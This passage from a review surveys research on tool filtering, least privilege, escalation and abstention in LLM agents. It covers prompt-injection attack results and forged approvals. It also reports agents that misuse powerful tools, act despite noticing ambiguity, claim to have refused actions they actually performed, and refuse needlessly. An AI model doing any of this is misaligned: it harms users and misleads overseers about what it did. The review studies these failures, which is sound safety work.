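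The tasks also suited the filter. Each had one intended sequence of tools, and every correct call returned a prepared answer. Tools for deleting and sharing files served as distractors. The list of known facts could only grow, so no step undid an earlier one. A tool for reversing a mistake could therefore be on the route to the user's goal only if the goal was to reverse that mistake.

If a real calendar search stopped working, the agent would learn no new facts, so the filter would calculate the same route and show the same broken tool again. Babu and Iyer acknowledge that an agent may then need "a small recovery set" of tools, but they didn't test one. By their figures, going from one tool to 100 adds about 22,000 tokens per task, or roughly 220 per tool, which suggests that always showing three recovery tools would only reduce the token saving from about 90 to about 87 percent.

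### Dropping tools with no measured utility

The filters above choose tools for the moment. Iskandar and Gamez (2026), in *Eta Given Delta*, propose a measure for deciding which tools to drop altogether. They define the marginal utility of an agent's i-th tool call as

Δᵢ = P(solved | calls 1 to i) − P(solved | calls 1 to i − 1)

A tool call's effect is the change it makes in the probability that the agent solves the task. Estimating this directly would require many reruns, so a second language model reads the record before and after each call and judges only whether the probability rose. A tool counts as useful if most of its calls are judged to have raised the probability. Iskandar and Gamez recommend using this result to decide which tools to keep, and say that developers can safely remove a tool that isn't useful.

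The measure was tested on 25 tasks in which agents had to fix software faults. Three optional tools let the agent read the software's logs, the developers' chat, and their tickets, which record problems and plans. Basic tools such as the terminal were always available. The table shows how many of the 25 tasks each agent solved.

| Optional tools | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Logs, chat and tickets | 8 | 9 |
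| Logs only | 9 | 9 |
| None | 6 | 5 |

In the runs with all three tools, the judge rated 52 of GPT-5.3-Codex's 79 calls to the logs as useful, but only 7 of 49 calls to the chat and 23 of 76 to the tickets. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the same pattern. Removing chat and tickets avoided many unhelpful calls without reducing the number of tasks solved. Iskandar and Gamez conclude that both tools are redundant for this kind of work.

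That is a reasonable way to save effort, but 25 tasks can't show that a tool is never needed. Even if none of them needed the chat, the 95 percent upper bound on the share of tasks that need it is about 11 percent, by the reasoning behind the rule of three. The agents also failed at least 16 of the tasks with every tool available, and those failures provide little evidence about which tools a more capable agent would need. If only the nine solved tasks count, the bound for tasks the agent can solve rises to 28 percent.

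The measure also undervalues insurance actions, because it counts the calls that raise or lower the chance of success without weighing them by how much they change it. Suppose one call to a tool raises the chance from 0.2 to 0.9 and ten others each lower it by 0.01. Together the calls raise the chance by 0.6, but the tool's score is 1 − 10 = −9. A tool that the agent never calls scores zero, which also counts as not useful, so an emergency tool would fail any test that doesn't include an emergency.

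The order in which the agent reads its sources also matters, because if the logs and the chat both identify the fault, its success is credited to whichever it reads first. Iskandar and Gamez didn't test chat and tickets without the logs, so their results don't establish whether these tools could serve as a backup when the log service is down. All three tools they removed were read-only. They didn't remove tools that change things because they suspected that the agents couldn't complete the tasks without them.

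### The case for withholding powerful tools

Removing a tool can also prevent harm. Under the principle of least privilege in computer security, a program should have only the authority its current task requires. This is particularly important for language-model agents because of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read. An agent asked to summarise an email doesn't need tools for sending or deleting email. If it has those tools when it reads a malicious message, safety depends on the model refusing to follow the message's instructions.

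Iyer and Babu's second paper, *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026), adds this principle to their filter. A risky tool now appears only if it is the next step on the route and a required approval is on record. The tool for sending email, for example, needs a confirmed recipient. Only trusted steps, such as the user's confirmation, can create an approval, so text inside an email cannot.

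The researchers tested the filter with a program built to obey any hidden instruction for which it had a tool. Attacks always succeeded when the program had all 100 tools or ten chosen by matching words. They succeeded 25 percent of the time with the earlier filter and never with the new one. The two filters gave the same rates with seven language models, which also completed every task that legitimately required a risky tool. The new filter's protection doesn't depend on the model's judgement or the wording of the attack. But when the researchers let attackers forge an approval, the success rate returned to 25 percent.

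The same experiments show how such a filter can block necessary work. The filter scores each route by its number of steps plus λ times its total risk, where a medium-risk tool counts 1 and a high-risk tool counts 4. With λ set to 0.5, the filter planned short routes through risky tools, then withheld those tools because the agent had no approval. Half of the tasks that needed an approval failed. With λ set to 2, the filter chose longer routes that included getting the approval, and all of those tasks succeeded. Both settings stopped every attack, so security tests alone would not have shown that the second setting was better.

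If no trusted step can supply an approval, the filter withholds the risky tool and sends a request for outside help. This is sensible before an irreversible payment, where waiting usually does little harm, but dangerous if the withheld tool would stop a payment already under way and nobody answers in time.

There is also evidence that agents misuse authority without any attacker. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, gave eleven models 544 scenarios, each with three limited tools and three powerful ones. Any of the six could do the job. Six of the models used a powerful tool unnecessarily in more than 30 percent of scenarios. GPT-5.2 did so in fewer than 10 percent. It chose a powerful tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after one limited tool had failed in 13, and after two had failed in 35. The failures were temporary faults, such as connection errors, that didn't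 require more authority.

This is a strong argument for restricting access, especially when things go wrong, because agents then tend to try to use more authority than they need. But Yang and colleagues excluded every scenario in which only a powerful tool would work, so an agent that could never use powerful tools would get a perfect score.

Yang and colleagues also trained models to prefer limited tools, which reduced Qwen3-8B's unnecessary use of powerful ones from 64.9 to 27.0 percent. The training scenarios, too, always included a limited tool that was sufficient, much as "descend" is always useless in the corridor, so the training could suppress powerful tools where they are needed. The reward did allow escalation after the agent had tried enough limited tools, which may reduce this risk. Scores on general knowledge, mathematics and ordinary tool selection hardly changed after training,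 but none of these tests measures whether the model still escalates when it must.

### The tool filter in AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (2024) introduced a widely used test of prompt injection, with 70 tools, 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. One of its defences, the tool filter, has a language model choose the tools relevant to the user's task and hides the others. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025), GPT-4o completed 68.0 percent of the tasks with this filter when there were no attacks. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculated the results for 76 of the tasks and found that, with the filter, 6.5 percent of attacks succeeded and agents completed 69.7 percent of the tasks, about as many as without it.

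In these results the filter appears to do almost no harm, but few of the benchmark's tasks could reveal any. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen et al., 2026) found that only 6 of the 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan partway through. For most of the others, such as paying a bill from a named file, the request makes clear which tools the agent will need.

One benchmark has 60 tasks that all require replanning and take an average of 7.1 steps, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo. For example, a checkout page may ask the agent to log in first, but a filter that chose tools from the request alone may have left out the login tool. On these tasks, the tool filter severely reduced the amount of work completed. An emergency is an extreme case of the same problem because it creates a need that nobody mentioned at the start.

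Rules about when an agent may use a tool can fail in a similar way. *NOMOS* (2026) uses a language model to turn a company's written policy into rules that block tool calls. The model turned an instruction to authenticate customers first into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication was complete, including the only two that could authenticate anyone. An automatic check repaired this rule, but two rules can each pass the check and still block the actions needed to satisfy each other. In a workplace chat setting, another repair reduced successful attacks from 15 in 105 to none, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 57.1 to 14.3 percent.

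### What a risk label measures

A filter could treat tools differently according to how dangerous they are. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval*, labelled 6,108 tools from 1 to 5. Level 1 covers tools that only read harmless information. Level 3 includes lasting changes and access to sensitive data, and level 4 includes irreversible actions, security controls and system-level permissions. Their filter ranks each tool by

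relevance − λ × predicted risk

The request affects a tool's relevance but not its risk, which depends only on the tool's description. An optional rule then allows at most one tool of risk level 3 or above in a list of five.

Two figures for UltraTool, one of the benchmarks, show the trade-off. The first is the share of places on the tool list that go to higher-risk tools when the request doesn't need any. The second is how often the list includes a suitable higher-risk tool when the request needs one.

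| Filter | Unneeded higher-risk tools | Needed higher-risk tool included |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance only | 2.6% | 66.0% |
| With risk term | 1.5% | 50.6% |
| With risk term, smoothing and rule | 1.0% | 39.7% |

The strictest filter removed about 60 percent of the unneeded risky tools, but left out needed risky tools in 60 percent of cases instead of 34 percent. The general measure of ranking quality fell only from 0.558 to 0.522, so a designer who checked only that measure would have missed most of the loss. These figures may understate the loss, because a list counts as a success if it includes one suitable higher-risk tool, and some tasks may need two. Li and colleagues describe the loss as the expected cost of cautious filtering and leave the filter's setting to whoever deploys the system.

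The labels are uncertain. Three language models assigned them from the tools' names and descriptions, and the researchers reviewed cases of strong disagreement. A human expert who independently labelled 150 tools gave the same level for 60 percent and was within one level for 77 percent.

The main problem, which perfect agreement wouldn't solve, is that the scale measures only the harm a tool can do and not whether the agent may need it to limit damage. Revoking a stolen access key is a security control, so it belongs at level 4, and rolling back a faulty software release would also rank high if it needs system-level permissions. Deleting a file is irreversible whether the file is a customer's only copy or a leaked list of passwords.

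The optional rule also rejects any tool whose description is too similar to that of a tool already on the list. This reduces clutter but can also remove a backup. Two tools with opposite effects, such as granting and revoking access, may have very similar descriptions, so the filter could treat the tool that undoes an action as a duplicate and reject it. Comparing what the tools do, as some of the reinforcement-learning methods for detecting duplicates did, would avoid this error.

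### What the benchmarks leave out

A benchmark can measure the harm caused by a missing emergency tool only if its tasks require a tool that the filter tends to drop, and something goes wrong after the agent has started. The table compares the tests described so far.

| Test | Tasks that need a tool the filter may drop | Surprises midway |
|---|---|---|
| Babu and Iyer, 102 office tasks | None; the filter computes the intended route | None |
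| Repantis and colleagues, 600 ToolBench requests | 212 for a list of five | None; no tool runs |
| Iskandar and Gamez, 25 software faults | Unclear; only three reading tools removed | None added on purpose |
| Iyer and Babu, 182 tasks | Some, if the filter blocks the approval route | Hidden instructions, no tool failures |
| UltraTool, with risk labels | Requests that need a higher-risk tool | None; no tool runs |
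| AgentDojo, 97 tasks | Probably few; 6 need replanning | Hidden instructions |
| AgentDyn, 60 tasks | Probably many; all need replanning | Obstacles and new instructions |
| Yang and colleagues, 544 scenarios | None, by design | Temporary tool failures |

Other researchers do study unexpected failures. *Bench2Robust* (2026) adds faults to existing benchmarks so that the agent must retry, switch to another tool or recognise that nothing will work. Performance fell in 69 of 70 combinations of model and task set, by up to 46.7 percentage points. *When Tools Fail* (2026) tests whether agents can replan on tasks that may be solvable with different combinations of tools. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) found in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* that four agents recovered correctly in only 19 to 68 percent of runs with faults.

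In these tests, agents often handle failures badly even when a remedy is available, but the tests don't measure how much worse the agents would do if a filter had hidden that remedy. A researcher could measure this by testing agents on the same faults with the full list, with the filtered list, and with the filtered list plus a few recovery tools. If agents did badly with all three, they would need better training in recovery, since adding tools wouldn't help.

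### Harm from acting and harm from being unable to act

A designer needs to estimate both the expected harm from misusing each powerful tool and the expected harm from not having it. The following invented figures for an office agent show why a single risk label can't replace both estimates.

| Per 10,000 tasks | Revoke an access key | Transfer money |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if the tool is missing | 2 needs × 5,000 = 10,000 | 20 needs × 10 = 200 |
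| Harm if the tool is available | 4 mistakes × 500 = 2,000 | 1 theft × 50,000 = 50,000 |
| Better choice | Keep | Withhold |

Tools for revoking keys and delaying payments would both get a high risk label. Revoking a key by mistake locks somebody out for a while, but failing to revoke a stolen key can let a thief copy a whole database. Delaying a legitimate payment is usually a nuisance, but a fraudulent payment that goes through may be impossible to recover.

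Misuse rates are harder to estimate than accident rates because attackers adapt. Once an attacker finds a message that makes the agent transfer money, they can send it to thousands of agents, so a rate measured before the attack became known would be far too low. This favours withholding tools that attackers can profit from. It can also favour keeping tools that limit damage, since an attacker with a stolen key benefits if the agent can't revoke it. But attackers can also misuse protective tools, for example by tricking an agent into revoking everyone's keys.

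A designer can often avoid this choice by making the tool narrower. An agent might be able to revoke only the key it is using, or roll back only its own last change. This keeps the remedy available while leaving much less to misuse. Where a tool must stay broad, the designer can require approval and check that the agent can still get it during the failure the tool is meant to fix. If the approval for restoring a database is stored in that database, the agent can't use the tool when the database fails.

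## Experiments on quitting, handing over and declining to answer

An agent that lacks the right tool, or the approval to use it, can still stop, ask a person for help, or say "I don't know". Researchers call declining to answer or act "abstention". It can be an insurance action, rarely right in ordinary work but important when instructions are unclear, information is missing or something has gone wrong. Designers can offer it to almost any agent because it needs no special access. But agents often fail to abstain when they should, and some kinds of training make them far less likely to do so.

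### Telling an agent that it may quit

Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tested quitting with 12 language models on ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks. Another language model simulates the tools, which include bank accounts, smart locks and medical records. Each request is harmless but leaves out something important, and the simulator sets up situations in which a careless assumption is likely to do damage.

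Every model attempted the tasks with three prompts. The first was an ordinary agent prompt that didn't mention quitting. The second added that the agent could quit at any time. The third told the agent to quit if it couldn't rule out harm from any of its possible next actions, or if it needed more information to act safely. It also said not to quit if the agent had a definitely safe action or could safely find out more. A language model then scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

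| Average change from the ordinary prompt | Quitting merely allowed | Instructions on when to quit |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, all models | +0.17 | +0.40 |
| Safety, six proprietary models | +0.22 | +0.64 |
| Safety, six open-weight models | +0.12 | +0.15 |
| Helpfulness, all models | −0.01 | −0.03 |

The models behind these averages differed widely. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 34 percent of the tasks when the prompt allowed it to and 72 percent when it also received the instructions. Its safety score rose from 1.01 to 1.46 and then 2.22. GPT-5, which began with a much higher score of 1.78, almost never quit until it received the instructions, and then quit 12 percent of the tasks. Llama 3.1 8B never quit, even when told to.

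One example shows why the bare offer had so little effect. A user asked the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note contained two addresses. With the ordinary prompt, the agent assumed the first was right and sent the money. With the bare offer, it noticed the ambiguity but reasoned that being helpful meant completing the task, and sent the money anyway. Bonagiri and colleagues call this bias a "compulsion to act". With the instructions, the agent reasoned that the transfer was irreversible, quit, and asked which address to use. The bare offer let the agent quit but, unlike the instructions, did not specify when quitting was the better choice.

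The experiment tests the effect of how an option is described more than the effect of removing it. Even with the ordinary prompt, the agent could end a task by giving a final answer, and quitting also ends the task, but with an explanation. The third prompt also urged general caution, and no version gave the same warnings without mentioning quitting, so some of the improvement may have come from the agent taking more care rather than from quitting.

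The small loss of helpfulness also needs careful interpretation, because most models scored only about 1 out of 3 before they could quit, so their scores could not fall far, and every task contained a gap that might justify stopping. An agent that quit 72 percent of ordinary tasks would be useless. The safety score covers only the risks of the agent's tool calls, so an agent that quits before doing anything risky scores 3. If all of Claude 4 Sonnet's quits had scored 3, its remaining tasks would have averaged 0.2. Either it continued with the most dangerous tasks, or it quit some tasks after already taking a risky action.

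### A cost model for handing over

Quitting leaves the task undone, while handing over, or escalating, lets a person decide. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, treat this as a comparison of two costs. Let h be the cost of a person's time, w the cost of a wrong action, and p the probability that the agent's own decision is right. Acting costs (1 − p)w on average and escalating costs h, so the agent should escalate when

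p < 1 − h/w

If a mistake is four times as bad as asking, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 75 percent sure. An agent that overestimates its accuracy by 10 percentage points will ask only when its actual accuracy is below 65 percent.

Rare disasters make the rule much more demanding. If a mistake is 10,000 times as bad as asking, the agent should act without asking only when it is more than 99.99 percent sure it is right. An agent that is certain but right only 99 percent of the time won't ask, and its expected loss will be 100 times the loss from asking. A designer would need to check the agent's confidence over a great many cases to detect this error.

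The model also assumes that somebody is available, gives the right answer, and replies before the delay does any harm. A designer could add the harm from waiting to h. If a person's time is valued at 1, a mistake at 4 and a delay at 2, the threshold falls from 75 to 25 percent. In a fast-moving emergency, an agent should therefore sometimes make a decision itself that it would otherwise refer to a person.

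DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on four main kinds of decision, such as whether a lender had approved a loan or whether a hotel guest would cancel. Each case came with a hint and its accuracy, for instance that lenders had approved 91 percent of applicants with credit scores above 700. The model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate. All eight escalated less often as the hint's accuracy rose, but they differed greatly in how accurate it had to be before they usually acted. The table shows the accuracy at which each model was equally likely to act or escalate, estimated by fitting a straight line.

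| Model | Accuracy at which it escalated half the time |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% |

A figure over 100 percent means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if it were always right. Model size did not consistently predict caution. The larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini was far less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano. Replacing one model with another can therefore change how often an agent asks for help, even if its instructions stay the same.

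The models also misjudged their own accuracy. The researchers removed the hints and inferred each model's confidence from how often it escalated. These estimates averaged between 76 and 97 percent, while actual accuracy averaged between 75 and 80 percent. GPT-5-mini's average was nearly right only because large errors cancelled out. It underestimated itself by up to 38 points on loans and overestimated itself by up to 27 points on judging whether comments were toxic.

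The researchers then looked for ways to make two of the models follow the 75 percent threshold. The table shows how often each made the right choice between acting and escalating.

| Help given, besides the hint | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Statement of the costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Telling Qwen3.5-9B the costs, or giving it room to reason, did little alone, but the two together helped. Training the same model on worked examples of the calculation raised its score further, to almost 100 percent, even on film recommendations, which were not part of the training. But the calculation relies on the accuracy stated in the hint. When the hint was missing, the trained model made up a figure, usually between 75 and 85 percent, and at this cost ratio it chose correctly only 48 to 68 percent of the time.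 It had learned to calculate when to escalate but not to judge its own accuracy, which it would need to do in an unfamiliar emergency because nobody will supply that figure.

### Noticing that something is wrong

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a tool for asking questions of a person, played by a language model. They introduced three to five gaps into each of 300 programming and database tasks by removing information or making it ambiguous or contradictory. Agents could hardly ever guess what was missing. The tool supplied the information only if a question addressed one of the gaps.

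| Database tasks | Solved with full information | Solved when the agent had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

On the programming tasks, no model solved more than 9.4 percent when it had to ask for what was missing, counting a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. The GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing. Claude often noticed, but in 45 percent of its failures in one category, it recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway, like the agent that saw two Bitcoin addresses and picked one.

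Most of the gaps became apparent only during the work. When Claude could read the task description but not explore the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61 to 11 percent. A filter that chooses tools from the request alone would have equally little basis for including the tool for asking questions.

The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model, Qwen3 32B. It received a reward of 0.3 for each relevant question, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a final reward for the share of gaps it had found. After training, it asked better questions and solved more tasks, and training on databases also helped with programming. But every training task had something missing, so the model had no practice in recognising when it needed no help.

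*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents both act and abstain when they should, using 263 pairs of tasks. The agent can properly complete one task in each pair. The other task has a single change, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or conflicting evidence, that means the agent should refuse or ask. The agent passes only if it acts on the first task and abstains on the second, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

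The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5 percent of the pairs. On average, the models handled 80.6 percent of the tasks they should have done but only 59.1 percent of those they should have declined. A model that completed one task in a pair was, if anything, slightly less likely to decline the other (average correlation −0.10). The models were no more careful with tasks that would change something, such as sending a payment, than with tasks that only required a report.

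Timing mattered as well as the decision itself. Seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 2.6 percent of the runs that called for abstention, the agent carried out the action and then told the user that it had refused. In another 17.8 percent, it held back, which prevented harm, but didn't tell the user. When the evidence for abstaining appeared only partway through the task, 74 percent of the failures came after the agent had seen it in a tool's output and could have stopped.

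### Why paying for correct answers discourages "I don't know"

Developers often train models to reason by giving them problems with known answers, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess that is right with probability p gets an average reward of p, while "I don't know" always gets 0, so even a poor guess never scores lower than admitting ignorance. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *To Answer or to Abstain* that this kind of reward does not encourage models to abstain.

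The arithmetic of a common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), makes this concrete. The model attempts each problem several times, and each attempt gets the score

(reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. Suppose that out of eight attempts, two are correct, five are wrong and one is "I don't know". The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct attempts score +1.73 and the other six score −0.58. If all eight fail, they all have the same reward and each scores zero. The score for "I don't know" is therefore always negative or zero.

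Wrong answers receive the same negative score, but they resemble correct answers more closely because both work towards a definite result. Rewarding correct answers therefore probably strengthens the habit of answering in general. This habit can carry over to questions that have no answer, because the network uses the same weights for all questions, as it did for the corridor and the staircase.

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Each problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. They then tested the models on mathematical and factual questions that nobody could answer from the information given. The models weren't good at declining before training, and training removed most of the ability they had. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct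 declined 30 percent of the unanswerable questions in one mathematical set before training and 8 percent after. The rates fell for all four models, and 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set ended below 10 percent.

In one problem, someone wrote consecutive whole numbers, starting with 1, on a blackboard and erased one. The model had to find the erased number from the average of the rest. The researchers made the problem impossible to solve by deleting the condition that the numbers started with 1. The trained model assumed that there were 18 numbers and confidently answered 37.

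*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on a wider range of situations, using over 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some rested on false premises or outdated information, and others lacked a necessary fact, such as the weight of a dog whose owner asks how much medicine to give it. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24 percent less on average than the models they were built from. They abstained less even in mathematics and science, the subjects their reasoning training had covered.

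That comparison doesn't separate reinforcement learning from other ways of teaching a model to reason. Tülu 3's developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training, so the stages can be compared. Learning from examples and from people's preferences made the model abstain more in most situations, though not when the context was incomplete. Reinforcement learning with checkable answers then made it abstain less.

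Giving a model more room to reason improved its accuracy on answerable questions but left abstention unchanged or made it worse. The reasoning often included doubts that the final answer omitted. A prompt that described when to abstain helped both kinds of model, just as instructions on when to quit helped agents. This suggests that training makes models much less likely to use the option but doesn't entirely remove their ability to use it.

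### Putting the option back, and the price

The simplest fix is to include training problems for which "I don't know" is the right answer. Song and colleagues replaced 10 percent of the training problems with unanswerable ones and, on those, rewarded the models only for declining to answer.

| Model | Unanswerable mathematics declined, without → with the new problems | School mathematics correct, without → with |
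|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 90% → 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 83% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 80% → 80% |

Three of the four models also became much better at declining factual questions, though the unanswerable problems added to their training were all mathematical. Accuracy on answerable questions fell further as the share of unanswerable problems grew. When half the training problems were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on answerable questions fell from about 55 to 45 percent. A language model had written the unanswerable problems by altering solvable ones, and in a manual check about 13 percent of its alterations were faulty. Any altered problems that were still solvable would have taught the models to decline questions they could answer.

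Zhai, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, tried to prevent needless refusals by penalising them. Apart from a point for correct formatting, their 3-billion-parameter model received these rewards:

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable question | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Unanswerable question | None exists | 0 | 0.3, or 1 if it explains what is missing |

They also trained versions without the penalty and without any unanswerable questions.

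| Version | Answerable questions correct | Answerable questions declined | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% |
| No unanswerable questions in training | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% |
| No penalty for needless refusal | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% |
| Full method | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |

Compared with the original model, the full method raised accuracy and increased needless refusals by only 1.6 points. The model in the second row, trained without unanswerable questions, is a better comparison for judging how much performance is lost by keeping the option to decline. It got 10 points more of the answerable questions right than the full method and hardly ever declined them, but it also lost nearly all its ability to decline when it should.

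Under this penalty, the model loses a point for saying it can't work out an answerable question, but loses nothing for a wrong answer. It therefore learns to recognise missing information but not the limits of its own ability. That may be acceptable in a mathematics exercise, but for an agent whose wrong action could wipe a database, a designer would have to penalise the wrong action more heavily than the needless refusal.

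Zhang and colleagues directly rewarded refusal in agents that search Wikipedia to answer questions. With a refusal reward of r, answering gives a higher average reward only if the chance of being right is above r. A refusal reward of 0.05 should therefore discourage only guesses with less than a 5 percent chance of being right. Yet an agent trained from scratch with this reward refused 99.9 percent of the questions and answered none correctly. When trained without the refusal reward, the agent answered 49 percent correctly.

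Zhang and colleagues explain that refusing is much easier than completing a multi-step search. If an agent early in training succeeds less than once in 20 attempts, refusing brings more reward at first. Once the agent refuses nearly every time, it searches too rarely to learn that searching could bring about ten times as much reward. This reverses the problem with the "descend" action, because here the useful action that disappears is answering.

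When the researchers first taught the agent to search with 5,000 examples from a stronger model, the collapse didn't occur. They also tried a refusal reward that varied with the difficulty of the question:

r = 1 − p^γ

Here p is the estimated chance the agent answers correctly, and γ is a setting that controls how willing it is to try. With γ = 0.2, the reward for refusing is 0.13 on a question the agent gets right half the time and 0.45 on one it gets right 5 percent of the time. Answering brings a higher reward on average when the chance of success is above roughly 25 percent. The method also lowers the reward during training if the agent refuses more than expected and raises it if the agent refuses less. The table gives the results per 1,000 questions for agents that had learned from the examples first.

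| Refusal reward | Correct | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 552 | 12 | 436 |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 488 | 239 | 273 |
| Fixed at 0.8 | 426 | 441 | 133 |
| Varying, γ = 0.2 | 529 | 192 | 279 |

The varying reward prevented about as many wrong answers as the fixed reward of 0.2 but kept 41 more correct ones. Compared with no refusal reward, it led to 23 fewer correct answers and 157 fewer wrong ones. That tradeoff is good wherever a wrong answer does appreciable harm. The varying reward requires an estimate of p for every training question, which the researchers obtained by running an earlier version of the agent. A designer can't make such an estimate for an emergency that the training questions don't include.

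Zhang and colleagues also tried adding unanswerable questions, as in the mathematics experiment. When these questions made up 30 percent of the training set, an agent trained from scratch refused 52 percent of ordinary test questions, and its accuracy fell from 47 to 31 percent. An agent that had learned from the examples refused only 2 percent. A designer therefore can't assume that a proportion that worked for one agent will suit another.

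### More refusal or better judgement

A model can decline more unanswerable questions by becoming more reluctant to answer anything, or by getting better at telling which questions it can answer. If it declines whenever its confidence falls below a threshold, raising the threshold will make it decline more answerable questions as well as more unanswerable ones. It can decline more unanswerable questions and fewer answerable ones only if its confidence becomes a more accurate measure of which questions it can answer.

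*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested the difference with 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable questions about the game Minecraft. The unanswerable questions concerned features added after the date of the documents the models could consult. To abstain correctly, a model had to say that it lacked the information, and claiming that an unfamiliar item didn't exist did not count.

Three of the models had been specially trained to abstain. One of them, Trust-Align 3B, correctly abstained on 89.3 percent of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7 percent for its base model, but it attempted only 43.6 percent of the answerable ones. The researchers compared all three with the best combinations of abstention and willingness to answer that the other models achieved. The three matched or came close to those combinations but did not exceed them, and their added caution came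 with fewer useful answers.

Abstain-R1, one of the three, had better results in its own tests. On questions similar to its training data, the original model declined answerable questions more often than unanswerable ones, by 9 percentage points. After training, the model declined unanswerable questions more often, by 48 points. On a set of questions that played no part in the training, this gap grew only from 15 to 23 points, so the improvement in judgement seems to carry over only partly to unfamiliar questions.

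Better information had a larger effect. When Thakur and colleagues gave the models five relevant passages from the documents, average correct abstention rose from 17.1 to 56.4 percent, and accuracy on answerable questions rose from 24.3 to 68.5 percent. The passages helped the models identify what the documents covered. Letting the models search up to two more times hardly changed accuracy but lowered correct abstention to 46.4 percent, perhaps because extra material on similar items made a guess look better supported. Larger and newer models were not reliably better at abstaining.

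### Having the option, choosing it and overusing it

A valuable option can look worthless if the agent uses it badly. In tests by Trinh and colleagues, agents that couldn't ask questions solved almost none of the tasks. With a tool for asking them, GPT-5.3-Codex solved 5 percent of the database tasks, so a designer who tested removing the tool would measure a loss of about 5 percentage points. But the same model solved 86 percent when it had all the information, so an agent that asked the right questions could have gained more than 80 points from the tool. The measured loss is small because the agent used the tool poorly, and the remedy would be to improve how it uses the tool. Similarly, once training has taught a model never to say "I don't know", forbidding the phrase would make no measurable difference.

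Overuse is also easy to miss, because tests of abstention contain many cases that call for it, whereas ordinary work may contain very few. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 questions are unanswerable and that a model declines at the rates measured for Abstain-R1. It will rightly decline 68 questions and needlessly decline about 2,020, so 97 percent of its refusals will be mistakes. The original model already made most of these mistakes before the training. The training adds 59 correct refusals and about 158 needless ones, which is worthwhile if a made-up answer does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as a needless refusal. If only 1 question in 10,000 is unanswerable, that threshold rises to about 270 times, and the training is worthwhile only where a made-up answer would do serious damage.

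In these figures, the only harm from a refusal is the lost answer. But an agent that takes actions can also do damage by stopping. Quitting before it cancels a flight delays the traveller a little, while quitting afterwards leaves them without a seat. At that point, it may be safer for the agent to try to restore the booking, or to find a person who can, than to quit.

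## What deployed products do with rarely used tools

Companies that run agents for many customers have records of which tools those agents call. Several use these records to decide which tools an agent sees from the start. Most demote the rest instead of deleting them. Their published accounts describe well how demotion works in everyday use, but not how it works in emergencies.

### GitHub Copilot: from 40 tools to 13

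GitHub cut Copilot's default tools from about 40 to 13 because it found that, with the full list, the agent ignored explicit instructions, used tools incorrectly and made unnecessary calls. The 13 core tools are for surveying a project's structure, reading and editing files, searching, and running terminal commands. GitHub put the others in four groups, for notebooks, web pages, the editor's workspace and testing. Each group appears to the model as a single entry, like a folder.

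Agents with the shorter list solved 2 to 5 percentage points more of the tasks on programming benchmarks. In live use, their responses started 190 milliseconds sooner on average and finished 400 milliseconds sooner.

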